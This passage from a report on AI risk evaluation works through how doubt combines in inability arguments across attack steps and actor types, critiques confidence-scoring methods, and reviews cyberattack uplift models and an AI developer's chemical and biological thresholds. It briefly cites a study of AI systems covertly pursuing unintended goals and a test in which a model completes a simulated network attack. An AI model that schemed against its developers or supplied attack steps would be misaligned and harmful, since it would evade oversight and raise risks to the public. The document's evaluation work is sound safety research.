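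The reanalysis of the cloning task suggests that both sides are partly right. Bad plans stopped 31 of the 60 people who requested materials, and a better model could fix a bad plan. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so manual skill or something else at the bench remained a serious obstacle. A developer can reasonably cite hands-on difficulty as evidence that novices will struggle, but should not assume that the difficulty is permanent. The developer needs new evidence for each generation of models, with separate results for planning and manual work.

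Some actors can also avoid the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, a laboratory robot did the handling while the model wrote the instructions. All three runs succeeded, which shows only that the success rate is probably above 37%. Few attackers own a laboratory robot, but a lack of pipetting skill would not stop one who does.

The same is true of a trained laboratory worker, who already has the hands-on skill and is more likely to notice when a model recommends the wrong materials. If that worker lacks only a plan, the developer has to show that the model cannot provide one, and evidence about tacit knowledge will not help.

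## How doubt adds up across steps and actors

A developer who has tested every relevant cell of the step-by-actor table will still be unsure about each one. The proxy task may have been harder than the real step, or an attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did. The residual doubt about a sub-claim is the probability that it is false, given all the evidence. A 5% doubt about one step may be tolerable, but an inability argument depends on several steps, and the same doubts combine very differently in whole-task, gap-closing and missing-step claims.

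### Success rates and residual doubt

A model's success rate and a developer's residual doubt are both percentages, so they are easy to confuse. The success rate is a fact about the model, while the doubt is how unsure the developer is that the rate is low enough.

Residual doubt about an inability claim is different from the model's success rate. Suppose a developer knew that a model succeeds at step C in exactly 0.4% of runs. Actor X, who lacks only C and can pay for 117 runs, would have about a 37% chance of at least one success. That is below the 50% threshold, so the model does not supply C. The developer knows that the claim is true and has no residual doubt, even though the model sometimes succeeds. A second developer, who has watched a model fail in all ten of its runs, still has a lot of doubt.

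The doubt left by a 95% confidence bound can be more or less than 5%, depending on how likely the model was to be able to do the step before the test. After 506 straight failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.6%, just low enough for X. Suppose the model either succeeds in 0.6% of runs or cannot do the step at all. If both were equally likely beforehand, the failures reduce the chance that it can do the step to 4.5%. If the developer had reason to start at 90%, perhaps because a slightly weaker model could already do the step, the chance is still 30%.

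Barrett and colleagues point out that a claim can be highly probable after a test mainly because the developer already believed it, in which case the test contributed little. They suggest comparing the claim's probability before and after the evidence.

Repeating a test cannot remove doubts about the test itself. A failed test is good evidence about X only under five conditions, including a fair proxy task and strong elicitation. If those conditions together guarantee the claim, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the doubt about step C could be as high as 5%.

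### The same doubts under three claims

In the example with steps A to E, X lacks C, Y lacks B and D, and Z lacks A, B, C and D. Suppose the doubt about each step is 5%. For simplicity, assume again that a model can supply a step to everyone or to no one, so that each step has one doubt rather than one for each actor.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, all consistent with the evidence. The model can supply A in 50 of them, B in 50, and so on. The doubt about each larger claim depends on how these groups of 50 overlap.

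The whole-task claim is false only where all five groups overlap. If the doubts are independent, the product rule gives 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But if the five groups consist of the same 50 possibilities, the doubt about the whole-task claim is 5%, which is the maximum because the overlap can't be larger than any one group.

The missing-step claim is false if the model can supply at least one of A, B, C and D. E does not matter here because all three actors can do it. If each of the four sub-claims carries an independent 5% doubt, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, leaving a doubt of 18.5%. If all four are false in the same 50 of 1,000 possibilities, the doubt is 5%. If no two are false in the same possibility, the four groups of 50 cover 200 possibilities, and the doubt is 20%.

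The gap-closing claim is false if the model can supply C, which is enough for X, or both B and D, which is enough for Y. If the doubts are independent, the probability that the claim is false is 0.05 + 0.05² − 0.05³, or 5.2%. The last term subtracts the case where the model can supply all three, which would otherwise be counted twice. However the doubts are related, the probability is at least 5%, because C alone is enough to make the claim false. It can reach 10% if the model can supply B exactly when it can supply D, and never when it can supply C.

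These results come from four general rules. For doubts d₁ to dₙ:

- **All are true, if independent:** d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ
- **At least one is true, if independent:** 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)
- **All are true, whatever the dependence:** at most the smallest doubt, and at least the sum of the doubts minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative
- **At least one is true, whatever the dependence:** at least the largest doubt, and at most the sum of the doubts, or 1 if the sum is larger

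Mathematicians call the last two rules Fréchet bounds. The upper limit in the last one is also known as the union bound.

The choice of claim affects which tests are worth repeating. If the doubts are independent, halving the doubt about C reduces the doubt about the gap-closing claim from 5.2% to 2.7%. Halving the doubt about B reduces it only to 5.1%, and further tests of A make no difference. For the missing-step claim, halving the doubt about any one of the four steps reduces the total doubt from 18.5% to 16.4%.

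### When the doubts share a cause

Independence is a poor assumption when the same team tests the same model on every step. If the team's prompts and tools are weak, it may underestimate the model on all of them. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance that weak elicitation hid an ability to do all five steps, and that each step also has its own independent doubt, which brings the total doubt about that step to 5%. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

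| Claim | Independent doubts | Half the doubt shared | All the doubt shared | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task | 3 in 10 million | 2.5% | 5% | 0% to 5% |
| Gap-closing | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Missing-step | 18.5% | 12.1% | 5% | 5% to 20% |

One real inability is enough to make the whole-task claim true, so that claim is false only if all five inability claims are wrong. Five independent mistakes would almost never happen together, but weak elicitation could cause all five at once. This shared cause makes the whole-task claim 80,000 times as doubtful as it would be if the doubts were independent.

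The missing-step claim becomes less doubtful when mistakes occur together. A single mistake refutes it, so a second mistake in the same possibility does no further damage, and more of the remaining possibilities contain no mistake.

A shared cause still makes a false missing-step claim more serious. If the doubts are independent, a false claim is wrong about only one step in 92% of cases, but if they are fully shared, it is wrong about all four, and even Z could finish the project. The chance of that rises from about 6 in a million to 5%, which matters a great deal if there are far more people like Z than like X. The comparison also holds the doubt about each step at 5%. A reviewer who finds signs of weak elicitation should normally raise all of those doubts, which makes the missing-step claim more doubtful too.

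The opposite kind of dependence is less common but possible. Suppose someone reports anonymously that the model has helped a person with exactly one of steps A to D, without saying which. If the report is 20% likely to be true and there is no other reason for doubt, the doubt is 5% for each step and the full 20% for the missing-step claim.

A developer who does not know how the doubts are related can use the top of the range. For the missing-step claim, this raises the figure only slightly, from 18.5% to 20%. For the whole-task claim, the safe figure is 5%, and a developer needs strong evidence that the doubts are independent to quote 3 in 10 million instead.

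Another option is to estimate a chain of conditional probabilities, starting with the chance that the model can do A, then the chance that it can do B if it can do A, and so on. A model that is good at one step is often good at the next. If every link after the first is therefore 50%, the doubt about the whole-task claim is 0.05 × 0.5⁴, or 0.3%, which is 10,000 times the figure for independent steps. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use a similar chain for the risk that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They multiply the chance that it can do so, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance of an unacceptable outcome if it does. They find the chain useful for organising an argument but warn that numerical estimates from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

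### How sure a developer has to be about each part

A developer who wants 95% confidence in the missing-step claim needs more than 95% confidence in each step. With four independent steps, each needs about 98.7%, the fourth root of 0.95. The union bound gives almost the same answer, 98.75%, if the permitted 5% doubt is split equally into 1.25% per step.

The requirement rises with the size of the table. Fourteen independent steps need about 99.6% each. If the 70 cells in a table of 14 steps and five actors were all independent, each would need about 99.93%. Cells in the same row are closely related, so that figure is probably too strict, but a developer relying on that relationship would have to show how strong it is.

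None of this includes doubt about whether the lists of steps, routes and actors are complete. The developer also has to claim that each list leaves out nothing that would make the missing-step claim false. Adding these three completeness claims to the four steps gives seven parts. With 5% doubt about each part, the total doubt is 30% if the parts are independent and could be as high as 35%. To reach 95% confidence overall, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part.

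Such confidence is hardest to justify for claims that a list is complete. More test runs can reduce the doubt about a step, at least until most of the remaining doubt is about the test itself, but no comparable procedure exists for a list. If two teams' searches suggest that two of 25 routes are still missing, the developer can hardly be 99.3% sure that the list is good enough without separate evidence that the model would not help with those two routes.

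### Assurance 2.0 and the fragment that fell to zero

Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of calculation on the cyber template in early 2025. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases. It requires developers to make the argument logically sound, search for defeaters, and deal with any doubts that remain. Developers attach probabilities only after the argument passes the soundness check, starting with claims that rest directly on evidence and working upwards.

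The method offered two ways to combine probabilities. The product rule multiplies the confidence in every part, which is correct if the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. This is the union bound again, so it gives a safe lower limit on confidence even if the doubts are dependent. The sum is exact only when no two doubts can be true together, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as exact for independent doubts. For independent doubts, it slightly overstates the total doubt, giving 20% instead of 18.5% in the example.

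They applied both rules to an expanded fragment of the template's branch on novel attacks. The fragment's main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. They chose hypothetical probabilities for the fragment's seven parts.

| Part of the argument | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
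| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| The three activities follow each other without delay | – | 80% |

The product of the seven numbers is about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of minus 50%, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. This zero is only a lower limit, so the calculation cannot rule out any level of confidence. The inputs were invented, and they average only 79%.

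The reverse calculation is more informative because it doesn't depend on those inputs. For 95% confidence in the main claim, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3% under either rule. The same arithmetic applies to any seven claims that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues consider that level extremely difficult to reach when the evidence is expert judgement about a new technology. They think confidence in a completed version of the template could easily be very low, even zero, and note that 95% may be too low for severe harms.

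They also list several weaknesses in the method. Both rules treat all parts as equally important and necessary. The product rule ignores shared causes, although monitoring, revising and shutting down may all depend on one team and one budget. The inputs are also subjective. As a partial remedy, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

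An odd weakness of this scoring is that a more thorough safety case can get a lower score, because each added claim with some doubt reduces the total. If a developer divides step C into two parts and gives each a doubt of 5%, the doubt about the missing-step claim rises from 18.5% to 22.6%, even though the model has not changed. Assurance 2.0 lets developers adjust the result upwards when an argument uses smaller and better-justified steps, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective.

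If 5% was the right doubt for all of C, the doubts for its two parts must add up to 5%. If a closer look shows that each part deserves 5%, the original figure was too low, and the worse score corrects that error.

Barrett and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, therefore recommend using the numbers mainly for comparisons. The fragment has two defeaters: some past novel attacks went undetected for weeks, and managers under pressure sometimes ignore shutdown procedures. Refuting the first would raise the illustrative confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. The first would also take less effort to refute in their example, so Barrett and colleagues would investigate it first.

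### A second line of evidence for the same step

A developer can raise confidence in a claim by adding a second, different kind of evidence for it, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, but these calculations assume that every new part of an argument is one more thing that can go wrong. The second piece of evidence helps most when it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if the claim were false.

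Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) develop this reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore how the argument works. For diverse evidence, they multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. The combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the confidence is 99.5%.

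Combining independent kinds of evidence could greatly strengthen the missing-step claim. Suppose that automated tests and a trial with people each leave a 5% doubt about every step from A to D. If the two kinds of evidence fail independently, the doubt about each step is 0.25%, and the doubt about the missing-step claim is at most 1%.

A shared cause of error now works against the developer. If the automated tests and the trial both used poor tools, or both lacked anyone skilled at using the model, the doubt about each step could still be 5%. The doubt about the missing-step claim could then be up to 20%, despite twice as much evidence. A second line of evidence is therefore most useful when different people gather it by different methods.

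Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by adding a side-claim that the evidence is diverse and multiplying the result by their confidence in that claim. If that confidence is 90%, the total falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and the developer still has the tests even if the second analysis adds nothing.

Multiplying doubts can also overstate confidence. Suppose tests alone leave the developer 95% confident in the claim and an analysis alone leaves it 90% confident, so multiplying the doubts gives 99.5%. If the developer was already 90% confident before seeing either result, the analysis added no information, and the combined confidence is 95%. If the developer started at 50%, the combined confidence is 99.4%, assuming the results are independent apart from their link to the claim. The rule therefore works well only when the confidence comes from the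 evidence rather than from what the developer believed before.

### Choosing the right rule

The rule for combining confidence in the parts of an argument can affect the result more than the inputs do. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their formulas with a three-part argument, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% in the parts. The sum-of-doubts rule gives 55%, the product rule gives 61%, an average gives 85%, and the rule for diverse evidence gives 99.7%. They want developers to choose a rule based on how the parts support the main claim. An average suits an argument that divides the risk into separate circumstances, such as two hazards that never occur together.

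Averaging does not suit the steps of an attack. A developer who averaged four steps at 95% would report 95% confidence in the missing-step claim. If new tests lowered confidence in C to 70%, the average would be 89%, but the chance that all four sub-claims are true would be at most 70%, and 60% if they were independent. The developer could also raise the average by splitting the strongest rows of the table into more rows.

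Bloomfield and Rushby re-examine the fragment from Barrett and colleagues and choose a rule that fits the argument. Each activity starts only after the one before it, so they use a chain of conditional probabilities. The three estimates of 48%, 81% and 56% are already conditional, and their product is about 22% before the final side-claim is included. The product rule is exact here, so the fragment's low score comes from its low inputs rather than from the rule.

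Critics doubt that any such rule is reliable enough for important decisions. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, reviewed 12 proposals for quantifying confidence and showed that the proposals can give implausible results. One example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When the confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to justify putting a critical system into service.

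Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject such an argument as unsound before anyone calculated a number. They also multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, so a nearly worthless list gives a confidence near zero. A missing-step claim should be treated the same way. But a moderate weakness that reviewers accept as good enough will pass the soundness check, so the choice of rule still matters.

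Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who work on safety cases and similar arguments. Thirteen viewed these methods negatively, and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that a single number can represent detailed evidence.

The extra work is another obstacle, though the calculation itself may take little time. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that three such methods would take 13 to 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. They assume that judging each piece of evidence takes five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that someone approved a document, but it is far too little to decide how likely a model is to help a novice with laboratory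 work.

### Doing without numbers

Goemans and colleagues set a qualitative limit on risk in their template, arguing that a numerical one would suggest more rigour than is currently achievable. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, offer a way to combine claims without probabilities. They mark a claim as true or false only if strong knowledge supports it, and otherwise as uncertain. Strong knowledge requires evidence that points clearly in one direction, has an uncontroversial interpretation, comes from a trusted source, and results from a sound method.

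Under this system, the missing-step claim is uncertain at best if knowledge is weak about even one of the steps A to D or about whether the lists are complete.

This approach avoids false precision and forces a developer to admit when a single weak test undermines the argument. But Hafver and colleagues had not yet tried it on real cases. It also treats a claim with one minor gap the same as a claim with no evidence, and it does not specify how much evidence counts as strong.

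The size of the doubt still matters to a decision about release. Bloomfield and Rushby express the overall risk as a weighted average:

risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + doubt × (risk if the argument is wrong)

Suppose the limit is a yearly probability of one in ten million, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Even if a model that supplies no missing step poses no risk, a doubt of 5% means that the yearly risk from a model that does supply one must be below one in 500,000. With a doubt of 18.5%, it must be below about one in two million.

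A claim of inability with 95% confidence therefore reduces the risk by at most a factor of 20. Any further reduction has to come from elsewhere, such as how rarely anyone attempts the attack, how often attackers fail even with the model's help, or the safeguards that an inability argument leaves out.

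## Partial help and the chance that an attack succeeds

So far, this report has treated a model as either supplying a step or not. If supplying a step means raising an actor's chance of completing it past 50%, a rise from 49% to 51% counts, while the much larger rise from 5% to 49% does not. An alternative is to drop the threshold and estimate how much the model changes the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

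If every step is required, that chance is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later p is the chance of completing that step if all the earlier steps have succeeded. Because the later chances are conditional in this way, the formula is exact even when the steps are not independent.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker's chances of completing them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.9. The overall chance of success is then 2.9%. A model that raises the third step from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the overall chance by ten, to 29%. A model that makes the fourth step certain multiplies it by only 1.25, to 3.6%. Help with a step of probability p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, which is 20 for the third step and 1.11 for the first. The third step is therefore the bottleneck for this attacker, regardless of what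 the step costs or where the developer sets a threshold.

Now suppose that each of the five steps has a 0.5 chance of success, so the attacker succeeds in 3.1% of attempts. A model that raises each chance by a quarter, to 0.625, raises the attacker's overall chance to 9.5%. Modest help at every step therefore makes the attacker about three times as likely to succeed.

The missing-step claim can easily be true despite this help. With a threshold of 70%, the attacker lacks all five steps and the model supplies none of them, so the claim is true. With a threshold of 40%, the claim is also true, because the attacker lacks no steps for the model to supply. Only a threshold between 50% and 62.5% would reveal the help.

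Small gains at each step matter more in longer attacks. Over 14 steps, a relative gain of 10% in the chance of success at each step multiplies the chance that the whole attack succeeds by 3.8, and a gain of 5% roughly doubles it. The possible gain is smaller when the attacker is already likely to succeed at each step. If an attacker has a 0.9 chance at each of five steps, even a model that made every step certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance by only 1.7.

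### Expected harm

The chance of success is one of four factors in the formula that Murray and colleagues use for harm:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

In the worked example, ten criminal groups attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each group makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million of harm a year.

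A model could double this harm without improving any step, by letting each group make 400 attempts. The factors also multiply, as the steps do, so if a model raises all four by a quarter, harm rises to about 2.4 times its original level. An argument that the model cannot help with any step covers only the chance of success.

Expected harm is also an average, so it can hide a rare disaster. A one-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has the same expected harm as 100 certain deaths. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles extreme outcomes poorly and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

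### Nine models of cyberattacks

The ransomware example is one of the nine SaferAI models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. It treats reconnaissance and preparation as certain to succeed, which leaves nine steps that can fail.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 61% |
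| Privilege escalation (gaining more control) | 70% | 76% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | not estimated |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | 70% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 90% | not estimated |
| Command and control | 90% | not estimated |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 85% | not estimated |
| Impact (encrypting files) | 80% | 82% |

Without AI, the chances of success at each step multiply to 6.4%. With AI, the chance at execution rises by 22%, the largest gain, and the other four rise by between 3% and 10%. Together, these gains multiply the overall chance of success by 1.6, to about 10%. At any threshold below 50%, these criminals count as able to do every step without AI, so a developer could truthfully claim that the model supplies nothing they lack.

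This multiplication is only an illustration. The figures with AI are the most likely values from a range of estimates, and Murray and colleagues warn that combining such values directly is statistically unsound. Instead, they ran a simulation that picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. For ransomware against small firms, the middle 90% of results for annual harm with AI ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

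The estimates for this scenario came partly from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers showed them hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and asked how an AI that could solve each one would change each factor.

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts. The researchers compared these simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing a step differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences also compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'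 estimate.

The table shows what the nine models imply for attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. The levels are RAND's and range from amateurs (1) to the most capable states (5).

| Scenario | Attacker's level | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | higher | higher |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | not higher | higher |
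| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | higher | higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | higher | higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | higher | higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | higher | lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | higher | higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | higher | higher |
| Espionage | 5 | not higher | lower |

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in phishing. In data theft using bought passwords, AI increased harm by raising the number of attacks without making each one more likely to succeed, so a test of individual steps would have missed the increase.

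The two falls are less informative. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so part of each fall may be unrelated to what AI can do. The same problem affects the result for data theft.

One of the study's shortcuts could also hide some of the effect of AI. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask about steps that already had an 85% or higher chance of success. Raising any one such step to 100% can multiply the chance that the attack succeeds by at most 1.18. But the ransomware model has four of these steps, and raising all four to 100% would multiply that chance by 1.7, slightly more than the combined effect of the five steps they estimated.

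Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between factors and scenarios more useful. Their AI results are also out of date. The best model they considered solved 55% of Cybench, one of their two sets of hacking exercises, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93%.

### Two estimates that differ sevenfold

Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance that an attack succeeds in two ways. For the first estimate, they took seven steps from the ransomware model, leaving out discovery and command and control, and applied them to a criminal group that takes over a company's network:

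0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.084

For the second estimate they used The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.60. They say both numbers estimate the same quantity and call the gap an open modelling question. They use 0.60 to calculate that AI would add $18 billion a year in harm from this tier of attacker. With the first estimate, 0.084, the figure would be about $2.5 billion.

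The gap depends partly on which version of the model Anterola and colleagues use. They treat 6 out of 10 as a more recent estimate for the same model, but it is an estimate for the newer version. For the first version, which scored 3 out of 10, the gap is less than fourfold.

The larger gap is unlikely to be due to luck, because a model with a true success rate of 8.4% would complete six or more of ten attempts in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. Anterola and colleagues also varied the chances of lateral movement and exfiltration, the steps where AI agents had the most trouble in the simulation. The product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12.

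The two numbers probably differ because they measure different things, although Anterola and colleagues discuss only part of this difference. The 0.084 is for criminals attacking defended companies without AI, since it uses the ransomware model's figures for a world without AI. The 0.60 is for an AI agent working alone on a practice network. AISI notes that its networks lack active defenders and defensive software, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access.

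The next table adjusts the first estimate for these differences one at a time. Like the earlier multiplication, it combines most likely values, so it shows only roughly how large the differences are.

| Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Seven steps without AI | 8% |
| Use the estimates with late-2025 AI | 14% |
| Remove initial access, because the test starts inside the network | 21% |
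| Remove file encryption, because a takeover does not require it | 25% |
| Treat running malicious code as certain, because no software blocks it | 41% |

The last figure is well within the 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts, which runs from 26% to 88%. The final adjustment is generous, since code can fail for other reasons. But the table doesn't account for weaker defences at the other steps or for repeated attempts. An agent that can try a step three times without penalty, with an independent 50% chance of success each time, will complete it 87.5% of the time.

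A safety case needs the chance that a criminal with this model would take over a real company's network. Neither number measures that, because the 0.084 figure leaves out the model and the 0.60 figure leaves out the criminal and most of the defences. A better test would have people like the criminals in the profile attack a defended practice network, one group with the model and a comparison group without it.

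The success rate without AI is just as important. In their table of harm, Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals at this level already succeed in 50% of attempts against large companies, so a success rate of 60% with AI is an increase of only a fifth. If criminals succeed in 8.4% of attempts without AI, the same 60% is a sevenfold increase. Newer test results, such as those AISI published for Zero Energy, don't measure how often criminals succeed without AI, so they cannot settle how large the increase is.

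### Skill that carries over from one step to the next

Another possible explanation for the gap is that someone who is good at one step is often good at the next. The product formula allows for this only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. If experts instead estimate how often a typical attacker completes each step, the product can be far too low.

Suppose half of attackers are skilled and complete each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of 3.1%. But skilled attackers succeed in 59% of attempts and unskilled ones almost never do, so the true overall rate is 29.5%, more than nine times as high.

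The conditional probabilities give the right answer. Half of all attackers complete the first step, and 90% of those who do are skilled. This group therefore has an average chance of 82% at the second step, and those who complete it have an average chance of 89% at the third. An expert who writes 50% for every step overlooks that most of the unskilled attackers have already failed.

Anterola and colleagues do not adjust their step probabilities for such correlation or for the attacker's tier. In their matrix, a second-tier criminal attacking a small firm has the same chances at initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and collection as a third-tier group taking over a network. For biological attacks, they propose estimating each stage separately for each type of actor.

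That approach is also better for cyberattacks, and it requires one product for each column of the step-by-actor table. In the example, an average of 29.5% would hide that nearly all successes come from skilled attackers, and it would also hide which attackers a model helps. If a model raised unskilled attackers' chance of success at every step from 10% to 20%, it would multiply their overall chance by 32, but they would still succeed only about three times in 10,000 attempts. If a second model raised skilled attackers' chance at every step from 90% to 95%, it would multiply their overall chance by only 1.3, but they would succeed 77% of the time instead of 59%. The second model would add far more successful attacks.

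### A numerical claim or a qualitative one

A developer could replace the missing-step claim with a probabilistic one, such as "this model no more than doubles any listed actor's chance of success". This claim would account for small gains at several steps, and it would depend less on how the table divides the attack into steps. For example, splitting a step with a 0.5 chance of success into two steps with chances of 0.8 and 0.625 leaves the overall chance unchanged, but could change whether an actor counts as lacking a step.

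In 2024, Goemans et al. doubted that anybody could yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably, but conceded that their qualitative limit leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Later attempts at numerical estimates largely support their caution. Estimates from human and simulated experts differed more than tenfold on the same scenario, and Anterola et al. and Murray et al. both say that their numbers should not guide release decisions without independent validation.

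But a developer who writes "no significant uplift" still has to judge how much the model helps, even though the phrase doesn't state an amount. One reader may take it to mean that no step's chance of success rises by more than a quarter, and another that the overall chance does not triple. In the second example, the first reader would accept the claim and the other would reject it. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, nobody would have noticed the sevenfold gap if Anterola and colleagues had described both chances as "moderate".

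Ratios are easier to defend than absolute levels because some of the unknowns cancel out. Raising the third step's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed, whether the first step's chance is 0.9 or 0.3. A developer can therefore estimate the ratio while knowing little about the steps that the model does not affect. But whether a doubling is acceptable depends on how likely the attack already was and how much damage it would do. For the ransomware groups, a doubling means another $102 million a year.

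Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold for biological attacks that an AI model would cross if it met two conditions. At the 90th percentile of simulation results, the model would have to raise the chance of a complete attack by more than a preset factor, such as two. The gain would also have to be concentrated in the stages that are hardest for physical or practical reasons. The researchers cannot apply this threshold yet because nobody has published the estimates it needs for each stage.

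They exclude gains at the planning stage because they expect these to barely change the chance of a complete attack while later stages remain very difficult. That is right if planning is already nearly certain to succeed. But a model that raises an actor's chance of succeeding at planning from 30% to 90% triples the chance of a complete attack, however difficult the later stages are. If those stages together have a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the overall chance rises from 3 to 9 in 100,000. That is still small, but when an attack could kill thousands of people, a developer should not dismiss a threefold increase without estimating how many people would try.

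The available evidence does not yet support even a modest claim about the ratio of success rates with and without AI. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the ratios for the three core tasks multiply to 1.6, while the ratio for completing all three was 0.79. These figures are compatible because the confidence interval for the second includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling. A developer therefore could not use this result to claim that the models at most doubled a novice's chance of completing all three tasks.

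## Company risk decisions that rest on steps and actors

Companies have to decide whether to release a model even when the evidence is this thin. Anthropic has published its reasons for a series of these decisions in enough detail for outsiders to place them in a table of bottleneck steps and types of actor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

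- **Known weapons (CB-1):** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons (CB-2):** the model can replace the scarce expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

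Anthropic suggests that the small number might be in the hundreds. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading international programmes. Anthropic measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The table shows which actors the two thresholds cover, and what kind of argument Anthropic makes for its newest models.

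| Actor | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a basic technical background | Covered; Anthropic relies on safeguards | Not covered |
| Trained biologist or chemist working alone | Not covered | Not covered |
| Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Not covered | Covered; Anthropic claims inability |
| Well-resourced team that already has one | Not covered | Not covered |

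The gaps in the middle column matter less than they seem to, because the safeguards apply to every ordinary user, whatever their training. The gap for beginners in the last column is also minor, because beginners lack everything the team lacks and more. But we can't infer anything about a team that already has its specialist and lacks something else. Anthropic acknowledged this uncertainty in May 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document in which it reports its tests of the model. It considered the model to be of limited help to actors who could not already develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up actors with existing expertise.

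### The new wording of the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold on May 26, 2026, and used the new wording in the risk report it published in August.

| | Before May 26, 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team |
| How much help counts | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Enough to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
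| How destructive the weapon could be | Far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

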